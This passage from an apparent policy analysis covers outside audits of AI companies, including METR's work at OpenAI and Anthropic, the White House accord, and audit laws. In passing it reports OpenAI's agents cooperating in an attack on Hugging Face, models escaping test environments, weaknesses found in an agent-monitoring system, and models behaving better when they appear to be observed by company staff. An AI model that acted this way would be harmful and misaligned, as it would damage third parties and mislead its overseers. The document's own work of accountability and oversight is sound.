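OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

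METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. It admitted in a footnote that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. METR was commendably frank about this, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

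OpenAI published its own report the same day, drawing partly on the investigators' work. The investigators had not seen the report in advance or checked its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

Access widened after the August investigation, which had not covered OpenAI's safeguards. METR's *Updates* for October describe a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March.

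### Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that outsiders would need to be able to verify the slowdown. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's central commitment, that each frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to start without waiting for its rivals.

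Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the terms would give evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and let them publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

On 15 October, after the dispute over publication rights that Reuters reported, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes, the six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic had no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. That was an improvement on the terms of the spring reviews.

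Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything, so evaluators would read the confidential material and report on it. It also cited its promise under the White House accord. It named two other evaluators: Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. It said it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

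### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its most detailed study of a single company. The study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could leave people less time to notice and fix problems.

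METR had started work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on 29 October. The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It saw test scores for unreleased models and data on staff numbers and computing power. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR didn't ask for or get access to try the unreleased models itself.

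Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can give clear instructions and grade the result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the tests had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that its models are less tuned to tests than other developers' models.

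METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, and without AI's help the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was very unsure of this share, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this estimate little weight because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

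Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. A company that agrees to an assessment like this should expect most people to hear the middle estimate without the range.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. METR could state this because its agreement let it disclose redactions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the right to disclose redactions, readers might have mistaken the index of test scores for METR's whole case.

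Anthropic said the redactions would keep other developers from learning how to speed up their own work. This is a better reason than companies have for most trade secrets, because a company that wants the industry to slow down should not publish advice on going faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to which cut. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would help readers judge whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

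Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should demand the full report.

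METR's access still exposed an important difference between Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up from AI, which was defensible, and its less reassuring private view. In its published August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the unpublished version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

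METR also published a review of that part of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it. Reviews would depend less on management's goodwill if an outside body used such a power.

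### Whether METR is independent enough

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, first because of personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, but an evaluator with friends at the company could still meet them.

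Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that placing evaluators among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expected evaluators to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. He also insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. Evaluators therefore have to spend a lot of time with staff without becoming loyal to them. METR could reduce this risk by rotating its team and having colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic write the conclusions.

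METR responds to such concerns mainly by disclosing its ties and keeping control of its methods and conclusions. Its findings are some evidence against capture, since a team that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have mentioned the survey respondent who never answered or the gap between the public and private risk reports. But ties are more likely to affect which questions a reviewer pursues and how strongly it words its conclusions, and those effects are hard to see from outside. METR's footnote about OpenAI shows that the worry is reasonable.

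Gyges also considered METR too small. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so a team of six has one evaluator for more than 800 of them. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should let it hire. But qualified people are scarce, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone for every kind of job on the development team. For now, someone has to choose the few questions that six people can examine closely.

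Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the law. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore covers where the evaluators work but not what they can do if the company refuses to cooperate. Ending the access now would embarrass Anthropic, but it has already dropped its well-known pause pledge. A fixed term of access and a duty to announce any early end to it would help until a law gives evaluators firmer rights.

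Working inside a company may also affect an evaluator's results. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, told models that different kinds of people were using them and compared the answers. The models tended to be more cautious when told that the user worked at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses an employee's account may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

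### Why the companies agreed

The attack clearly prompted OpenAI's decision, since it let the investigators in within weeks and their questions were all about the attack. OpenAI invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data, although a fuller report was likely to look worse. This suggests it wanted to understand what had happened, as well as reassure the public. METR also helped its case by publishing a list of questions the day before OpenAI agreed. Anyone who hopes to investigate the next incident should have a proposal ready before it happens.

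Anthropic's motives are harder to separate. It began the reviews in October 2025, well before the July attack, the White House accord or its filing to sell shares. That is the best evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction, though the veto meant it was not risking very much. It had given METR much deeper access by 12 August, a month before the accord, so the accord cannot easily explain that step. Politics may better explain why Anthropic made an existing relationship a public and continuing commitment, since it cited the accord when announcing it.

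The share sale may also have played a part, though the timing doesn't prove a commercial motive. METR's assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and a careful reputation could have appealed to some investors. The main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, alarmed people worried about safety but could just as easily have attracted investors.

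### How far these were audits

In each case, outsiders used non-public information to reach conclusions the company did not control, which most earlier testers could not do. A full audit would also check whether the company's safety practices meet stated criteria, which these reviews largely did not do.

| Work | Closest description | What outsiders learned | What was missing for a full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
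| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, spring 2026 | A limited audit of particular claims, at about AAL-1 | Anthropic's evidence was weaker than its conclusions | Freedom from a veto, and checks on whether staff followed the company's policies |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | An incident investigation | How the agents cooperated and why they attacked | Any judgement of OpenAI's safeguards or repairs |
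| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | A study of one risk, with some of the access of AAL-2 | Progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Anthropic's private view was less reassuring than its public one | Tests of the unreleased models, evidence that readers could check, and a judgement of the company's safeguards |

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to an audit in purpose, because METR judged whether the evidence supported specific safety claims. In the November assessment, reviewers had much better access but mostly measured how fast the company was moving. The OpenAI investigation was closer to an accident inquiry, which can establish what went wrong in one incident without examining the rest of the company.

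METR could combine these strengths at Anthropic without any new access. Its embedded team could take one promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as putting a particular safeguard in place before using a new model internally, and check the records of the last three models to see whether staff kept it. The answer would reveal little of use to a rival, so Anthropic would have much less reason to redact the evidence.

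## Bringing the other companies along

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders read confidential records, but an accident at a company that has never had a deep outside review could be just as dangerous as one at either of them. Some of the other companies may accept an audit once one or two rivals have, while others will wait until nearly all have. So the order in which someone approaches them can affect how many accept.

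### How one audit can lead to six

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one person breaks a window, a second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow.

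The same can happen with six AI companies.

| Company | Rivals it wants to see audited first | Total audited once it joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C and D | 2 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 6 |

Suppose B is slightly more cautious and wants to see two rivals audited first instead of one. A gets its audit and everyone else waits. An observer might conclude that five of the six companies oppose audits, although three of them are waiting for only one more company to be audited.

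The best company to approach second is the one closest to agreeing, even if others are larger or more dangerous. In the stalled industry, B, C and D each need one more example before they will agree. If a bank persuades any of them to move early, that brings the number of examples to two, and the other four then join on their own. Persuading F would have the same effect but would probably be much harder. More generally, a campaigner can list the companies from most to least willing and look for the first one that wants more examples than there are companies ahead of it. Adoption will stall at that company, so a contract or an insurance discount helps most there.

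Nobody can observe these thresholds, and companies may not know their own. A trusted go-between could privately ask each board whether it would accept an audit if two rivals did. The go-between could also collect signed promises that take effect only when enough companies have signed. In the stalled industry, all six companies could sign on those terms. Each would then have five audited rivals, which is enough even for F.

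Some rivals also matter more than others. Granovetter considered crowds in which people are influenced more by friends than by strangers, and Anthropic's decisions probably matter more to OpenAI than those of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. A company that wants an audit so that it can stand out, as Jin's health plans seemed to, may become less willing as others join, so it is best to approach it early.

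By late 2026 two companies had allowed deep reviews, so the most useful company to approach next is one that would agree after seeing about two others do so. Google DeepMind looks more promising than xAI. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and its chief executive has proposed an industry testing body. xAI did not answer the survey and got an F.

The process can also happen in reverse. If all six companies in the table have auditors and C drops out, F has only four audited rivals left and drops out too. That leaves E with three, so it also drops out, and only A, B and D remain. If F had left first, everyone else would have stayed. The companies that were easiest to recruit may therefore be the most important to keep, and they should have the longest contracts.

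### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

A joint programme can bring in a whole industry at once, but the easiest way to get reluctant companies to join is to ask very little of them. American nuclear operators asked more of each other than most industries do. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

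About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work and grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting but does not make them public. An executive whose plant did badly has to face peers whose own companies would suffer if it had an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

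Peer pressure still had limits. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years but could not get its owner to change until the government's nuclear regulator acted. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put heavy pressure on the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

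Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer over the 1980s and 1990s. Government rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

An AI programme could not copy INPO completely. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and had little to lose by showing their methods to an engineer from another state. If a Meta engineer inspected Anthropic, Anthropic would worry about revealing its training methods. Independent evaluators could inspect the companies instead. The meeting of chief executives would be much easier to copy, since the companies in the White House accord have already agreed to meet regularly. Their auditors could present each company's results by name at one meeting a year.

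### What Responsible Care changed

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which helped members limit the damage from one another's accidents, had much weaker checks. When the American trade association launched it in 1988, members had to follow its codes, but no outsider checked whether they did.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox argued that a scheme without penalties attracts companies that want cover for poor performance.

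Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year over this period, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline.

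But in a separate study, the same two economists found that membership substantially reduced accidents. Both findings may be right, because an explosion makes the news and harms every member's reputation, while a slow release of chemicals often goes unnoticed. Members therefore had a stronger shared interest in preventing explosions. Similarly, AI companies might work hard to stop their agents from hacking other firms, because the victims can detect it, but do much less about risky internal uses of their models.

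In the mid-2000s the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory. There is less research on the years since then, and it has not settled whether certification led members to pollute less. One reason to doubt it is that the auditors certify a company's management system, as ISO 42001 auditors do, and not its emissions.

### TRUSTe and adverse selection

A weak certificate can be worse than useless if it mainly attracts companies that need to look good. Economists call this adverse selection, and TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites are a well-documented example.

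*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Brian Livingston reports that SiteAdvisor rated 2.5 percent of about 515,000 popular sites as bad, but 5.4 percent of the 874 sites with a TRUSTe seal. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

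Edelman considers a certificate useful only if good applicants are more likely to hold it than bad ones. On these figures, 0.37 percent of bad sites had the seal (about 47 of 12,900), compared with 0.16 percent of good sites (about 827 of 502,000). Bad sites were more than twice as likely to have the seal, so a well-informed customer should have trusted a site less after seeing it.

TRUSTe's checks were weak enough to explain this. It relied mainly on user complaints and on sites' statements about themselves. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to make a change as a result. By one count he cites, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. The sites also paid TRUSTe, so stricter rules would have cost it income.

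TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe's own programme erred towards trusting them. It also said that two of the sites Edelman had criticised were no longer in the programme. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor's tests covered junk mail and spyware as well as privacy. But most customers would expect a site with a trust seal not to send them hundreds of unwanted emails.

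A competing seal, BBBOnline, did much better. Datamation reports that SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 284 BBBOnline sites as bad, or 1.1 percent. BBBOnline also charged the companies it certified, but it evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau. A seal can therefore be worth something even when the companies it certifies pay for it, if it is hard enough to get.

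TRUSTe's early members included reputable companies that preferred private certification to government rules, and Edelman suggests that their reputations later made the seal valuable to less trustworthy sites. If users are slow to notice that a seal is no longer reliable, bad sites can profit from it for years. An AI audit programme that starts with the most careful companies could decline in the same way if it relaxes its standards to recruit the rest.

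The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case and that the company said it had missed less than 10 percent of the checks. In 1999 the FTC had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules.

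### The Global Network Initiative

Technology companies already have some experience of a joint programme with confidential assessments. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Accredited assessors examine each company's policies and how it handled particular cases, and a board that includes the outside groups decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort.

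In January 2014 the initiative announced that all three founding companies had passed their first full assessment, but outsiders learned little about the cases behind that decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had resigned three months earlier because American secrecy rules stopped companies from telling the initiative about government surveillance. Putting critics on the board can make a programme fairer, but their approval means much less if the assessors cannot see the most important records.

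### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 got six companies to act together. The American Presidency Project, an online archive, lists the two-page text as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists six signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got beyond a test environment.

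The accord has four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and this monitoring should cover risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that these controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should also assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

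Amazon and Microsoft, which made safety promises to the White House in 2023, are not among the six signatories. Both supply AI to many businesses, and Microsoft trains large models of its own. Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and every Chinese developer are also missing. The accord therefore leaves out several companies whose accidents could damage the signatories' reputations, although Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one".

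In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Under it, the companies are to develop shared standards, and they could agree on a definition of an auditor as part of that work.

As Desai points out, two companies could currently keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might pay for months of work at AAL-2, while the other pays a friendly consultant for two weeks of interviews. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) notes that careless competitors can undercut auditors who do the work properly. With only six companies to serve, a careful auditor that loses two or three bids might leave the business.

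The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the task force. Stan lists five commitments.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
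| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance |

The order is awkward, because a company may choose its auditor before it has written the standards the auditor will check. The auditor could then usefully criticise the drafts, but someone who helps write a standard should not later judge whether it is good enough. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, so its first meeting will probably show little about how it handles bad news.

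As of early December, most of the promised hiring had not happened. It is unclear whether any of the evaluators Anthropic named in October counts as its external auditor, because the term has no agreed definition. METR, for instance, has not published checks of all the controls in the accord.

Since all six companies will have an auditor, a company that wants credit for a serious audit has a reason to publish the auditor's name, the assurance level and the findings, even if its rivals don't.

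### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The companies may also create a permanent organisation to test models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

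FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. Its members pay for it, much as AI companies would probably pay for the new body. But the law requires most American brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

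A voluntary body could still do useful work that requires money and some cooperation, but not the power to shut a company down. It could define what an auditor is, keep a list of qualified firms and collect fees in a common fund, so that no company paid its own auditor. It could also assign auditors at random. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed measurements, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix faults. Members could accept that duty by contract. For example, each could deposit $50 million on joining and lose part of it if it released a model with a serious fault that an auditor had told it to fix. This would be a small sum for the richest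 companies, so much of the pressure on them to comply would still have to come from publicity.

Who sits on the board matters as much as the rules. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, calls for standards bodies to publish who funds them and on what conditions, and to stop any one interest from dominating. This advice fits an AI body well. Companies should have no say in choosing the members who represent everyone else. Otherwise, six AI companies could fill half the seats with their own staff and the other half with academics whose work they fund.

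In September, Musk proposed instead that companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the incentive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a company that will soon be testing their own models. A neutral laboratory could use rivals' expertise by letting them suggest tests, then run the tests and judge the results itself.

### Developers that stay outside

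Musk wanted "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part. That looks unlikely for now, because President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in the same week that he announced the accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Chinese companies would also have reasons to refuse if the auditors were American and the reports went to a task force chaired by the head of American intelligence.

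The absence of Chinese companies is a much weaker reason to refuse an audit than to refuse a pause, though American companies may use it as an excuse. A pause can leave a company behind its foreign rivals, but an audit slows it much less. Even an AAL-2 audit that costs a few million dollars is a tiny expense for a frontier developer, and it need not delay a launch if the auditor starts early.

Outsiders can also test models from some developers that never agree to an audit. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without its safety filters and test whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks. An industry body could do this for every important open model and publish the results next to those of its members. It would not see the developer's training records, unreleased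 models or internal rules, but fewer companies would go completely unexamined.

Chinese developers might more readily accept an auditor from a country that both the Chinese and American governments trust, or a Chinese auditor who uses the same published tests as American auditors. American customers could then compare the results even if no inspector crossed a border. This would suit narrow questions about a model's abilities. It would give much less confidence in a company's claims about its own conduct, because auditors in the two countries might have very different freedom to publish bad news.

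Small domestic developers need different treatment. Desai warns that a process too expensive for them would leave gaps in the market. A start-up that adapts someone else's model could have a short check of its changes and rely on the original developer's audit for the rest. A company that trains a frontier model should have a full audit, even if it has few staff and no customers.

### Signs that a programme is working

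An audit programme that is raising standards will sometimes embarrass its members. If no company ever fails, either all of them are excellent or the audits aren't thorough. Tarnbrook's staff estimated that their own company had a 0.3 chance of a serious bad finding. If each of the six companies in the accord has the same chance, and the chances are independent, all six would get clean reports only about 12 percent of the time. This would happen two rounds in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so after a second clean round readers should suspect the auditors.

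It also matters who discovers the faults. TRUSTe's job was to check its members, but the proof of violations came from outside complaints. If journalists and hacked companies keep revealing problems at AI companies that auditors had approved, the audits are too shallow. A fault that an auditor reports before anyone outside notices it is better evidence that the audits work than a long list of approved procedures.

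Outsiders should judge the programme's progress by results it does not control. Responsible Care's members could point to codes and meetings while their pollution worsened relative to similar plants. For AI companies, outsiders could track how often agents escape from test environments, how long repairs take, and how easily independent testers get dangerous help from a model. They should compare members with companies outside the programme, since better technology might improve everyone's results.

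If a group reports only its members' average results, it can announce progress when five companies improve and one gets worse, and the worst company can display the same badge as the best. Publishing each company's results makes the worst one harder to hide. So does a minimum standard that rises on fixed dates, with a public notice when a member misses it. INPO kept its grades from the public, but it told the other chief executives whose plant was failing, and a regulator and an insurer could make that failure expensive.

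Finally, a programme should be willing to lose a member. When a large company threatens to leave over a stricter rule, its rivals will be tempted to weaken the rule so that they can still claim the whole industry has joined. In most cases they should let the company leave. The other five companies could then use their badge to show that they meet the stricter rule, and customers would know which company had refused.

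## When voluntary audits turn into law

While OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies in the White House accord decide how much access to give auditors, lawmakers are deciding whether to make audits compulsory. People who want strict laws disagree about whether to welcome voluntary audits, because some expect them to help bring about a good law and others expect companies to use them to avoid one.

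### How early audits could help lawmakers

The hopeful argument is that voluntary audits let auditors discover which methods work, and lawmakers then copy those methods into law. Few people know how to audit a frontier AI company, and people can learn only by doing it, which requires access. Companies will give that access more readily, the argument goes, while a bad finding carries no legal penalty.

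The first premise is hard to dispute. The second has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both opened confidential records when no law required it. The last premise fits the history of American hospitals, whose private accreditation Medicare accepted as proof of quality. It also fits the newest laws, such as the one in Illinois that will require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Hardly any exist yet for frontier AI, so whoever audits AI companies in 2027 will help decide what that phrase means.

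However, Illinois lawmakers passed their bill in May 2026, before the investigation at OpenAI and before METR's staff moved into Anthropic. They acted without a long record of voluntary audits, although such a record may be necessary for the law to work.

### How early audits could get in the way

The opposing argument is that lawmakers usually act under public pressure, and a visible voluntary programme reduces that pressure. Companies also have to do less under such a programme than they would under a law, and they can abandon it once the public has lost interest. Adopting a voluntary measure to prevent, delay or weaken a law is called forestalling regulation.

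Internet privacy is a worrying precedent. American officials endorsed private seals such as TRUSTe's in 1999, and Congress then went more than two decades without passing a comprehensive privacy law. The weakened pause pledges also show that AI companies do abandon voluntary promises. But so far the White House accord has not noticeably reduced the pressure for a law. About two months after the companies signed it, members of Congress put forward two bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as the most comprehensive to date.

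Early audits could instead lead to a law that is too weak. If it becomes normal for a company to pay auditors to check its own policy, lawmakers may write that arrangement into law and consider the matter settled. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Private auditors will have a reason to oppose that option once they have built businesses. Reliable tests are also still hard to design, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes, so a law that required today's methods could keep poor ones in use.

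### What companies offer when they fear a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models companies that voluntarily cut pollution because they fear a law. The companies first choose how much to cut. The public then decides whether to pay to organise a campaign. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory limit. Companies that expect this may cut pollution just enough to make a campaign not worth its cost.

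Suppose an audit law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign for it would cost the public 12. The public would gain 18 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering voluntary audits worth slightly more than 18. If those audits cost the companies 14 and the law would have cost them 25, they save 11, and the public does slightly better than it would have by campaigning. But if the campaign would cost 25, voluntary audits worth just over 5 are enough to prevent it. Companies can therefore offer less when it is harder for the public to organise.

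Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by how many people in a state belonged to conservation groups, and found that releases fell faster in states with more members. This is consistent with the model, although companies in those states may also have had customers and workers who cared more about pollution.

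The public loses if voluntary audits are worth less than they seem. For example, if people value the audits at 18 when they are really worth 8, they give up a campaign that would have left them 10 better off. American factories had to report their toxic releases publicly, so people could see whether voluntary cuts were real, but AI companies publish no comparable figures.

The public can also lose by settling too late. Once campaigners have spent the 12, a law is worth 30 to them, so they lose by accepting an offer of 18. Much of the campaign work on AI is already done, since Illinois has a law and members of Congress have drafted three serious bills. Dropping those bills would now make sense only if voluntary audits were worth nearly as much. Companies could also cancel the audits after the campaigners had moved on, and a second campaign would cost another 12.

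### Why OpenAI supports audit laws

A company may support a law because it would hurt competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. A $1 million audit costs 2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, but only 0.01 percent for one that takes in $10 billion.

OpenAI's position on legally required audits has changed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual audits, and argued that Congress should set such rules. The governor vetoed the bill. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that included annual independent audits. It has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with an audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

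Khan warns that audit requirements could be a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier, depending on where the law sets its threshold and who pays. The Illinois law, one of three state laws that OpenAI wants Congress to build on, requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A wish to raise rivals' costs is therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's support, at least with a threshold that high.

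OpenAI's wish to limit state laws explains more. Its blueprint would have Congress adopt the common parts of the state laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state laws at once, while the federal tests, definitions and qualified assessors would take years to develop. The federal evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's own proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

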